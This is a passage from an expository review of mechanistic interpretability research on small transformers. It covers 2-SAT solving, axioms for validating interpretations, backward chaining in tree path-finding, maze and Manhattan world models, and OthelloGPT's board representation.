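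| Assignment | Violated, three clauses | Neuron | Violated, five clauses | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTF | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TFT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TFF | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FTT | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FTF | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FFF | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is satisfiable if any neuron is active, so the output weights only need to add the neurons up. This idealised version of the mechanism shows that the step is much easier than spotting a naked single in Sudoku, which a neuron can't do with the presence facts alone.

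The same difficulty arises if one neuron has to fire when either of two assignments satisfies the formula. Suppose clauses a and a′ rule out only the first assignment, and b and b′ rule out only the second. The neuron should fire for a formula with a and a′ or with b and b′, but not for one with a and b or with a′ and b′. No weighted sum of clauses can separate the first two formulas from the last two, for the same reason as with the four Sudoku boards. A real neuron described this way must either follow the description only approximately or depend on an earlier nonlinear step.

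Palumbo and colleagues describe individual neurons with logical expressions about which assignments satisfy the formula. One table of these descriptions covers all 32 assignments. Another has no positive term for TFTFF or TTTFT, so no neuron in it is described as responding when either assignment satisfies the formula.

Such an omission could matter. Ten random clauses over five variables leave an average of 32 × (3/4)^10 ≈ 1.8 satisfying assignments, so formulas with only one are not unusual. By symmetry, one of these two assignments would be the only solution for a sixteenth of those single-solution formulas. That sixteenth is the obvious place to check whether that table and the network disagree, though a neuron with negated terms might still give the right answer.

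### What the axioms require

The axioms draw on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs approximately. For example, an analyst might track only the signs of a program's numbers and conclude that the product of a positive and a negative number is negative, without calculating either number. This requires translating the program's actual values into the simpler description, in this case their signs.

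The analyst divides a neural network's computation into steps, proposes a simpler operation for each, and supplies two translations at each point between steps. The abstraction function, α, turns activations into the terms of the explanation, such as a list of clauses. The concretization function, γ, turns a description in those terms back into activations that the rest of the network can use.

Write z_i for the network's activations after step i, h_i for the explanation's version of that step, and s_i for the result of running the explanation alone from the input through step i. Four conditions form the core of the definition:

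| Condition | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α_i(z_i) = s_i |
| Component equivalence | α_i(z_i) = h_i(α_{i−1}(z_{i−1})) |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer stays the same when γ_i(s_i) replaces z_i |
| Component replaceability | The network's answer stays the same when γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(z_{i−1}))) replaces z_i |

A prefix is everything from the input up to a given step, and a component is a single step. Each condition needs to hold only approximately, and its error rate is the share of inputs on which it fails. Palumbo and colleagues measured these error rates for the 2-SAT transformer and presented them as evidence that their interpretation satisfies the axioms.

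In the 2-SAT case, prefix equivalence after the first layer means that the clauses decoded from the activations match the clauses in the formula. Component equivalence for the next step means that the second layer's neurons do what the explanation predicts from the decoded clauses, even if those clauses are wrong. A mistake in the first step therefore doesn't count against the second in the component test.

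If every component agrees with its description on a formula, every prefix must agree too, because each step passes the correct description on to the next. If the description of parsing were wrong on 2 per cent of formulas and the description of evaluation on 3 per cent, the whole explanation would disagree with the network at some point on at most 5 per cent of formulas. Gross and colleagues' proofs had no such protection against accumulating errors.

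### Agreement and replacement

An explanation can agree perfectly with a component and still be unable to replace it, because the abstraction function discards everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the first layer writes the clauses into the stream along with a running count of how often each variable occurs, and the second layer uses both. Decoding the clauses would give the right list every time, so the explanation would pass the agreement test. But if the analyst rebuilt the activations from the clauses alone, the second layer might give a different answer.

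Replacement tests have the opposite weakness, because they measure only the final answer. If a formula has four satisfying assignments, a replacement that loses three of them will still lead to "satisfiable". Because there are only two possible answers, even a replacement that erased the formula would match the network about half the time if half the formulas were satisfiable. Using both kinds of test catches much of what each would miss alone.

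The presence probes in the Sudoku network are evidence of agreement, and the edits along their directions left the rest of the stream unchanged. A replacement test would rebuild the entire stream at the end-of-clues token from a description of the board, then let the network continue. The test would fail if the later layers depended on anything missing from the description.

### What the analyst still chooses

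Checking all 32 assignments and following implications both give the correct answer to every formula, so their outputs are identical, but testing the intermediate steps can distinguish them. The clock and pizza algorithms similarly differ in what happens between the circles and the logits.

They can do so only if the translations are simple. The activations after the first layer contain the whole formula, so an elaborate abstraction function α could decode the clauses and compute all their implications. An equally elaborate concretization function γ could use those implications to find the satisfying assignments and set the second layer's neurons accordingly. The implication-following explanation would then pass all four tests even if the network did not follow implications. Limits on α and γ, such as requiring α to be a linear probe, are therefore part of the evidence.

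The analyst also decides how finely to divide the network. If the whole transformer counts as one step, the explanation only has to match the network's output. At the other extreme, an analyst could use the network's own weights as the explanation and leave the activations untranslated. That explanation would have no errors, but it would not help anyone understand the network. Low error rates therefore matter only if a person can also follow the explanation.

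The choice of test formulas also matters, because an average over random formulas could hide a failure on formulas whose only solution is TFTFF or TTTFT.

The axioms also don't require an explanation of attention. They compare a step's input with its output, so the claim "the first layer groups literals into clauses" can pass every test by describing the routing, without explaining how queries and keys produce it. If every clause takes up the same number of tokens, the explanation could be as simple as in the "+" model, with a head using position vectors to locate the other literal. Confirming this would mean tracing the attention scores back to those vectors, which the four conditions don't require.

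### Every formula, not most of them

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) addresses the same kind of problem by constructing a transformer rather than explaining a trained one. It proves that the model solves logical formulas by a known method called DPLL, which guesses and backtracks like the Sudoku solver behind Kniazev and Fijalkow's training data. DPLL may need many steps on a hard formula, but it doesn't have to list every assignment.

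The constructed transformer writes out its work as it goes. The proof uses a function, in the role of α, that translates the text so far into a state of the DPLL search. It then shows that, from any unfinished state, the model will eventually write text that corresponds to a permitted next state. This result resembles the agreement conditions, except that it holds for every formula of a given size.

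Even this proof doesn't explain how the transformer chooses which literal to guess next. DPLL leaves that choice open, and the proof defines the guessing rule as whatever literal the transformer picks. That definition is reasonable in a proof of correctness, since each guess is still guaranteed to be legitimate, but explaining a trained network would also require a simpler description of how it chooses.

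### After the axioms

Palumbo and colleagues published their paper at a machine-learning conference in 2025 under a new title, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. This version also applies the axioms to modular addition. It only sketches how they might apply to a language model's circuit for working out which of two people a sentence should name next, and doesn't measure the errors for that circuit.

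*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites the axioms in its work on finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Other researchers have used causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a simple model have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes a stricter version that ties each mechanism in the simple model to a particular part of the detailed one. For the 2-SAT transformer, this would mean identifying which parts of the network group literals, as well as checking that the output contains the grouped literals.

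None of these proposals has become the common standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a formal way to measure whether two interpretations are equivalent. Its glossary defines interventions and abstractions precisely, but it defines "mechanistic explanation" only informally, as "a symbolic algorithm, we can understand", and marks the formal definition as not applicable.

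## Finding a path through a tree and through a maze

The axioms behind the 2-SAT study allow an explanation to treat a whole layer as one step. Studies of path-finding networks go into more detail, but each covers only part of the computation from input to output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small transformer chooses its route through a tree. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) explains how two transformers build a map of a maze, but reports much less about how they choose a route. All three networks have six layers, read the connections as a shuffled list, and write out the route one step at a time.

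### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues generated random trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, followed by the goal, which is a leaf, and then the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It has 1.2 million parameters, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and one attention head per layer. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

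Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, give this example of the task:

- edges from the root: 4→8, 4→13
- edges below 8: 8→2, 2→5, 5→9, 8→11, 11→7, 11→15, 15→6, 6→14, 6→1
- edges below 13: 13→10, 10→12, 12→3, 12→0

If the goal is 9, the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. At the root, the network has to choose between 8 and 13, and finding which one leads to 9 requires looking several edges ahead. Searching upwards from 9 is easier than searching downwards from 4 because every node has only one parent, so there is never a choice to make.

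The network searches upwards, a method called backward chaining. In layer 1, the head copies each edge's parent to the position of its child, so the position of the 5 in 2→5 now holds the whole edge. The same head copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where the network will predict the next node. From layer 2 onwards, the head at that last position finds the edge whose child is the node it reached most recently, and copies the parent:

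| Layer | Edge the head finds | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 4 (the root) |

The climb has reached the root, so the head in layer 6 has nothing left to climb. The network outputs 8, then starts again from the goal to choose the next step. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. They are the reverse of induction heads, a common type of head that completes repeated patterns. For example, after A, B and then A again, an induction head predicts B.

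Linear probes support the first step. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected; a perfect score is 1. At the child's position, the score for detecting the whole edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position it reached only 0.19, because the causal mask hides the child, which comes later. The goal also became perfectly readable at the path positions after layer 1.

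For the first two layers, Brinkmann and colleagues also explained the attention patterns from the weights. The layer 1 head uses position vectors to match the query at a child's position with the key at the position just before it. The layer 2 head matches the goal with the child stored in an edge. The Sudoku network's routing still lacks this kind of explanation. In later layers, the same calculation became intractable because the heads also influence each other through the MLPs, so the evidence there has to come from interventions.

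### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

The main intervention was causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by replacing a component's activation with its activation on a different input. The experimenter chooses an input on which the activation should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right. In that case, the swap should not hurt the model's performance, even if the two inputs differ greatly in other ways.

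In the example above, the layer 3 head should write only the node two edges above the goal, which is node 2. To test this, the experimenter records the head's output on another tree in which node 2 is also two edges above the goal, and inserts that output into the original run. If the head's output also carried information about the rest of the tree that the model needed, the model's prediction would get worse.

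The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The share is 1 if the swap leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss to L_random.

For paths of up to five edges, Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100 per cent of the performance. That is strong evidence, though a somewhat lower score would not be. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so L_random is ln 35 ≈ 3.56. A model that narrowed the choice to the two possible children and picked one at random would have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every fork. If the intact network's loss is near zero, this model would recover about 80 per cent of the performance without searching.

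On longer paths, the swaps still did little harm in the first four layers. In layers 5 and 6, they made the network confidently choose wrong nodes, so the heads in those layers must do something other than climb one more edge.

Causal scrubbing checks what each head passes on, but the next step is unexplained. By layer 5 the last position has collected 9, 5, 2, 8 and 4, and the network has to output 8, the node just below the root. Brinkmann and colleagues don't show how it picks 8 from this list, and they don't analyse the individual neurons, which may help it do so.

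### When the goal is too far away

Each climb depends on the result of the previous one, so two climbs can't happen in the same layer. Layer 1 prepares the edges, which means a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges from the goal. The limit for this six-layer network is five edges, and the trees often have longer paths.

One tree in the paper has the root 9 and two long branches:

- 9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11
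- 9→7→8→14→4→3→2

If the goal is 11, five climbs lead through 10, 12, 6 and 0 to 15. The root is still four edges away, and the network has not yet determined whether the path starts with 1 or 7.

To get further, the network also climbs from other positions. Positions such as the commas between edges carry no information it needs there, so it uses them as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. In layer 1, each register token copies a node from the list, and it then climbs from that node in parallel with the last position.

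Suppose one register starts at 6 and another at 13. After layer 4, every climb has covered three edges:

| Position | Start | Nodes reached |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | 11 | 10, 12, 6 |
| First register | 6 | 0, 15, 13 |
| Second register | 13 | 5, 1, 9 |

Each of the last two layers can now copy over one partial path. Joined end to end, the three paths cover all nine edges, and the network can predict node 1. These starting nodes are only an illustration, but Brinkmann and colleagues found two registers that mattered to the prediction in this tree.

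The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Each register's starting node is mostly fixed. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node when 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. The match between position vectors and node tokens in the first head's QK circuit partly explains which node each register usually starts from.

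A probe trained to read a register's partial path after layer 4 reached an F1 score of 0.93. Its labels came from the attention patterns, so the result confirms that the registers store what the heads appear to collect. To test whether the network uses these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations with ones from other trees, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it had a significant effect beyond that, as backward chaining predicts.

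All of this evidence comes from prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. The order matters because the causal mask prevents a register from attending to edges listed after it. When the list runs upwards, the edges needed for a climb appear in sequence, and a register late in the prompt can attend to most of them. In a shuffled list, the next edge may come after the register, and the register's climb then stops. Brinkmann and colleagues report only preliminary observations that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different registers.

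### A rule of thumb for the remaining cases

When neither climbing nor merging determines the next step, the network uses a simple rule that favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. A leaf can't lead to a goal that is still several edges away, so the rule gives the right answer when only one of the two children is a leaf. If neither is a leaf, the network has to guess. Such forks are less common on long paths, because a tree with 16 nodes has few nodes left for side branches.

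The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry out this rule, and here the explanation does reach the logits. These heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. If both effects have size 1, the results are:

| Node | As a parent | As a child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child of its own | +1 | 0 | +1 |
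| Child of the current node, a leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere in the tree, with one child | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Elsewhere in the tree, a leaf | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The nodes already on the path also lower their own logits. Brinkmann and colleagues say the effects on other nodes roughly cancel. But in this simple version, a node elsewhere with two children would also end up at +1, so the real weights must differ or another component must rule out such nodes.

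Probes for the current node's children fit this timing, with F1 scores of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing over paths of all lengths, leaving intact what the last two heads read from the edges and registers, and recovered most of the performance. This is weaker evidence than the result for short paths, because the test didn't alter the parts that handle the difficult cases, and because even choosing by coin toss would recover most of the performance on this scale.

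### Faster searches and other graphs

Maltoni and Ferrara trained their own six-layer model on the same tree task and again found backward chaining, with partial paths merged in the last layers. They also found that training on complete paths was essential. A complete path includes easy predictions near the goal as well as hard ones at the root, so it works like a curriculum. Models trained without the intermediate steps tended to memorise or to exploit biases in the data.

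The depth limit applies only because the network has to find the route before it writes the first node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single layer can follow parents from the goal to the root if the model writes out each step and reads it back.

A network can search faster than by climbing one edge per layer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next node on a path through a directed graph without loops. Their networks had no causal mask, so every position could attend to the whole graph. Each node's position stored the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merged some of these sets. If 1 reaches 3 and 3 reaches 5, a merge records that 1 reaches 5. Two sets that each cover four edges can combine into one that covers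 eight, so the reach can double with every layer, while a deduction head adds only one edge.

To identify this procedure, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important weight depended on, which helps explain why a head attends where it does. They counted an example as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the correct path to the output. The method explained almost all the examples they tested in the trained models, but it didn't find the algorithm in an untrained one. However, it discards attention that fits neither merging nor copying from relevant nodes, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also use other procedures.

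The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, so their reach didn't double with each merge. A network trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could also manage 13 and 14 steps, but no more. On larger graphs, training often failed to produce a working search, and making the network bigger didn't help.

These results probably don't contradict backward chaining. Brinkmann and colleagues' registers already do a limited form of parallel search, but the causal mask restricts which positions they can attend to. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also gives a theoretical construction in which each layer after the second doubles how far ahead the model can check before a move. It proves that training can find the two-layer version but not the deeper ones, and notes that large trained models seem to search only approximately.

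Transformers can learn a different algorithm for a different kind of graph. Backward chaining depends on each node having one parent, but nodes in an undirected graph have no parents or children. *Spectral Journey* (2025) studied transformers that find shortest paths in undirected graphs. These models learned something closer to a set of coordinates for the graph's connections, derived from the structure of the whole graph. They use the distance between connections in these coordinates to help choose the next connection in the path.

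### The earlier search for a map of the maze

The maze studies started with how the network represents the maze. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained one network to solve mazes with forks and a smaller one to solve mazes without them. Each maze is a square grid, and the prompt lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them, then the start and the target.

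For the larger network, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a probe for each side of each cell to predict whether that side has a wall. Probes applied after an early layer, at the token that marks the start of the path, could reconstruct nearly the whole maze. Their accuracy slightly overstates what the network represents, because a probe for an outer wall is always right if it always predicts a wall.

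Despite this map, the network sometimes went through walls. On one set of new six-by-six mazes, it reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time but took a path without wall violations only 84.0 per cent of the time. So in about 15 per cent of mazes it reached the target by going through a wall. The map may have been wrong at those points, or the network may not have used it.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found a head that attends to cells one step away along open passages. But this head is in the smaller network, which didn't develop a clear linear map, so the two findings can't be combined into one account. The researchers tested neither finding with an intervention. They had only "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map affects behaviour, because the map and the network's performance improved at the same times in training. Spies and colleagues, who include several of the same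 researchers, later wrote that the earlier work had been unable to isolate causal features.

### Two ways to find the same connections

Spies and colleagues trained two larger networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6 per cent of mazes and Terry 94.3 per cent. Stan has a learned vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two positions into the attention scores.

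In the prompt, each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon. At the semicolon, heads in the first layer attend one or three positions back, where the two cells are. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's.

Stan's heads divide the cells like the squares of a chessboard. One head attends mainly to the "white" cells, and the other two mainly to the "black" ones. Any two neighbouring cells have different colours, so together the heads cover both ends of every connection. The result should also be much the same whichever cell comes first in the list, because the heads' attention depends on colour as well as position.

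Spies and colleagues traced this pattern to the QK circuit. In one head, the semicolon's query matches the keys of white cells, and the match between position vectors probably explains why the head attends one and three positions back. But after about position 100, Stan's heads shift to five and seven positions back, where the previous connection's cells are. Spies and colleagues don't explain how this affects the map.

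To look for connections without assuming what the heads do, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. They then fitted decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, to find which of the autoencoders' dictionary entries reveal whether a given connection is present. Terry and Stan each have one entry per connection, and Stan also has a general entry that is active at semicolons.

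The two analyses agree well for Stan. Spies and colleagues multiplied the cell embeddings by the heads' OV matrices to predict the direction that the heads should write for each connection. These directions closely matched the autoencoder's entries after Spies and colleagues accounted for the general entry, using a weight of −0.6 that they chose to make the match as close as possible. Choosing the weight this way does little to weaken the result, because one adjustable number can't produce dozens of separate matches.

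They also tested the link between heads and features directly. At the semicolon of a connection, they replaced a head's output with its average over mazes without that connection. The corresponding entry changed, and the results showed the same chessboard division. The Sudoku account has no comparable test. In Terry, the heads also affected the entries, but how they divided the work was much less clear.

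### Switching connections on and off

If the later layers use these features as a map, activating the feature for a missing connection should make the network plan its route as though the passage were open. Spies and colleagues tested this on up to 200 mazes per connection. A connection that isn't in the maze has no semicolon of its own, so they switched its feature on by setting it to its highest observed value at every semicolon. They switched features off by setting them to zero.

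In one of Terry's mazes, switching on the feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) made the network take a route through that passage. Rewriting the stream with the autoencoder but leaving the features unchanged didn't alter the route, so the rewriting itself didn't cause the change. In Stan, switching features on worked in 35 per cent of cases.

Switching features on generally worked better than switching them off. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. A simpler possibility is that later layers read the connection from the prompt, where the two cells are still next to each other after the feature is switched off. When the experimenter adds a connection, no token in the prompt contradicts it.

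The comparison also depends mainly on results from Terry. Every attempt to remove a connection failed in Stan, but these tests used mazes with one more connection than Stan's training mazes, and Stan couldn't solve them even before the edit. Its learned position vectors didn't generalise to longer prompts. Its failures therefore don't show that its features are hard to remove. When the experimenters added an extra connection as a feature, Stan could follow a route through it, which suggests that the later layers can handle a larger map than the input stage can.

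Stan's general entry may explain why linear probes had worked poorly for interventions. A probe's direction for one connection can include part of the general entry, so pushing along it would change more than that connection. Position may also matter, because the earlier probes read the map at the start of the path, whereas Stan and Terry store each connection at its own semicolon, where later heads can look it up. A network could use the connections stored at the semicolons without using the copy at the start of the path. Nobody has tested either explanation on the earlier networks.

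### A map doesn't choose a route

Spies and colleagues trace how the model turns the prompt into a map of the maze and show that later layers use this map, but they don't explain how those layers find the route. The tree account is strongest on that step, although its task is simpler. The prompt marks the parent in every edge, so a search that climbs from the goal never has to choose between neighbours.

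Backward chaining could in principle solve these mazes too. A maze without loops is a tree, and if the target is its root, every other cell has exactly one neighbour closer to the target. But the list of connections doesn't mark that neighbour, and a route across a six-by-six maze can be much longer than six steps, the most a six-layer network could climb at one step per layer. Stan and Terry would need to merge partial paths, rely on rules of thumb, or both. One way to look for merging would be to probe the semicolons in later layers for longer stretches of corridor.

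*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) separates the map from the choice of route in a much larger network, which has 48 layers and was trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The prompt contains only the origin, the destination and the turns so far, so the network had to store the streets in its weights. Earlier researchers had concluded from the network's mistakes that its internal map was incoherent.

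Beckmann and colleagues found directions for 4,516 intersections. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, these directions correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 90 per cent of the time. To check that the network uses the directions, they edited the stream as if the taxi were at a different intersection next to its destination. The next turn was correct for the new location in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with only 8 per cent when they used directions for random intersections. The layer-by-layer edits in the Sudoku study had no such control.

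The intersection directions raise the logits of legal turns. A separate part of the stream, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, encodes the direction to the destination and favours turns towards it. After they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees.

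A compass can also develop without a good map. A network of the same size trained on slightly noisy shortest paths had a compass almost as accurate, but its intersections were hard to tell apart, and only 17.1 per cent met the 90 per cent standard. When the experimenters repeatedly forced the taxis off course, this network reached the destination 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for the network trained on random rides.

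Even the better network made illegal turns on 8.5 per cent of long rides. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these to a weak signal for the current intersection, which let the directions of other intersections interfere. Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, so in many of those cases the network had a correct map but misidentified its position on it.

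## Othello: a well-mapped board and a partly known rule

Spies and colleagues could explain how their networks store a maze, but not how they choose a route through it. Research on OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, has been similarly uneven. Researchers can read the model's internal representation of the board almost perfectly and change single discs in it. After four years, they can explain only part of how the model computes this representation and uses it to predict legal moves.

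### The game and the network

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Rows are labelled A to H and columns 1 to 8, so A4 is on the top edge and B4 is just below it. The game begins with four discs on the central squares D4, D5, E4 and E5, and Black moves first.

A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and the player turns over every trapped disc. For example, if Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, B4 and C4 become black. If B4 were empty, the column wouldn't make A4 legal, but a line in another direction still might.

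In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, 25.3 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each input token represents the square played in one move, and the input includes no description of the board, the colours or the rule for turning discs over.

Random games contain no strategy to learn, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, such as 10 per cent each when there are ten. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that the network's top choice was illegal in only 0.007 per cent of cases.

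### From "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues first looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent in every layer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Small two-layer networks used as probes had error rates between 1.7 and 4.6 per cent in the deeper layers, so the board seemed to be present only in a nonlinear form.

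In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled each disc as belonging either to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes reached more than 99 per cent accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards.

The labels matter because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. If the stream encodes m along one direction, that direction indicates black on Black's turns and white on White's. No weighted sum of m and t can replace their product, so a linear probe can't recover the color from them, but a two-layer probe can. Like the digit-by-digit probes on the Sudoku network, the first linear probes tested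 for the wrong facts, in this case a disc's color instead of whose disc it was.

The network also uses these directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed its predictions by adding probe vectors to the stream. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, ran a similar test on 1,000 held-out positions. They edited the stream to represent a disc as flipped or removed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions matched those moves almost exactly, even after several edits at once. The test was generous, because they edited every layer and searched for the best edit strength separately for each position. It shows that a suitable edit exists, but not that one fixed edit always works.

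Singh and colleagues checked whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. After layer 5, their probes were right 99.4 per cent of the time. They then removed the probes' directions from the stream and trained new probes on the remainder, which scored 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three labels. The stream therefore holds no second linear copy at that point, though a nonlinear one could still exist.

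### Squares and labels as separate parts

The linear probes treat the board as 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions are built from shared parts. Their alternative probe learns a vector r_s for each square s and a vector f_c for each label c (mine, theirs or empty). It combines them in a tensor product representation:

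B = the sum over all squares s of r_s f_y(s)ᵀ

Here y(s) is the label of square s. A learned linear map estimates the matrix B from the residual stream. To read square s, the probe calculates r_sᵀ B f_c for each label c and picks the label with the highest score. If the square vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the other squares contribute zero and the score is f_y(s) · f_c. This is highest for the correct label as long as the label vectors have equal lengths.

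With 52 dimensions for squares and two for labels, the probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. The vectors for the 64 squares can't all be orthogonal in 52 dimensions, so they must overlap a little. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size with a standard method that doesn't separate squares from labels, accuracy fell to 85 per cent. The separation therefore accounts for much of the reduction in parameters.

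The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a vector's nearest neighbours belong to squares that touch its own square. The row and column gaps between two squares explain 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent, so the probe's design and the boards account for only part of the pattern.

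Lee and colleagues found a more compact description of the board code. They don't claim that OthelloGPT multiplies vectors in this way, or that it keeps squares and labels in separate parts of the stream. They leave how this description relates to the network's mechanisms for future work.

### One board code for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same design on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, the player removes trapped discs, and a move is legal if it touches at least one of the player's own discs.

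The probe directions for ordinary Othello had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those for the first variant in the early and late layers, but only about 0.67 with those for the second. Even so, editing the board in either variant worked nearly as well with probe vectors from ordinary Othello as with vectors fitted to that variant.

A third variant kept the ordinary rules but assigned the tokens to different squares. Its probe directions looked unrelated to the originals, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating each layer's directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors given the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues also estimated one rotation for the whole residual stream. When they applied it to ordinary games at any layer but the last, the network predicted the matching moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly.

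These results make the board code look robust, but they also show that knowing the code isn't enough to tell which rule the later layers apply to it. The variant that removes discs has a completely different test for legal moves, yet its board directions are nearly interchangeable with those for ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues found a circuit in the middle layers that helps determine which rule the network applies. By steering this circuit, they could change which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was possible in both games.

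### Keeping the board up to date

A conventional program would update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game, but OthelloGPT has to compute it in eight layers. If layer 5 completes the board at one position, layer 5 at the next position can't read it, because attention reads only the output of earlier layers. Readers discussing *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the network therefore has to work with partly computed earlier boards.

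Attention heads help by copying colours from earlier moves. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied this in a smaller Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained sparse dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer, then traced each dictionary entry back to the earlier entries that contributed to it.

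In one game, White had just made move 8. A head in layer 2 copied the label of a white disc from move 6, which was also White's move, so the label stayed the same. Another head copied the labels of three black discs from move 7. Because Black had made that move, those labels had to switch from one player to the other.

He and colleagues also explained why one head attends to the opponent's moves. Its high scores come from matches between position vectors and between features that mark whose move each token is. They explained only individual scores, but each attention weight depends on all the scores together. He and colleagues do not claim a general understanding of the network, since their circuits describe particular inputs.

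Maar tested the copying idea more broadly in the full-size network. Most of its heads attend mainly to one player's moves, in patterns that barely vary between games. Maar described their combined effect as a weighted average of each disc's earlier colours, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. To test this, Maar kept only the parts of the stream that encode colours and recent flips, along with the stream's average, and passed them through the attention layers. On filled squares, the resulting colours matched those from the full stream 81.8 per cent of the time.

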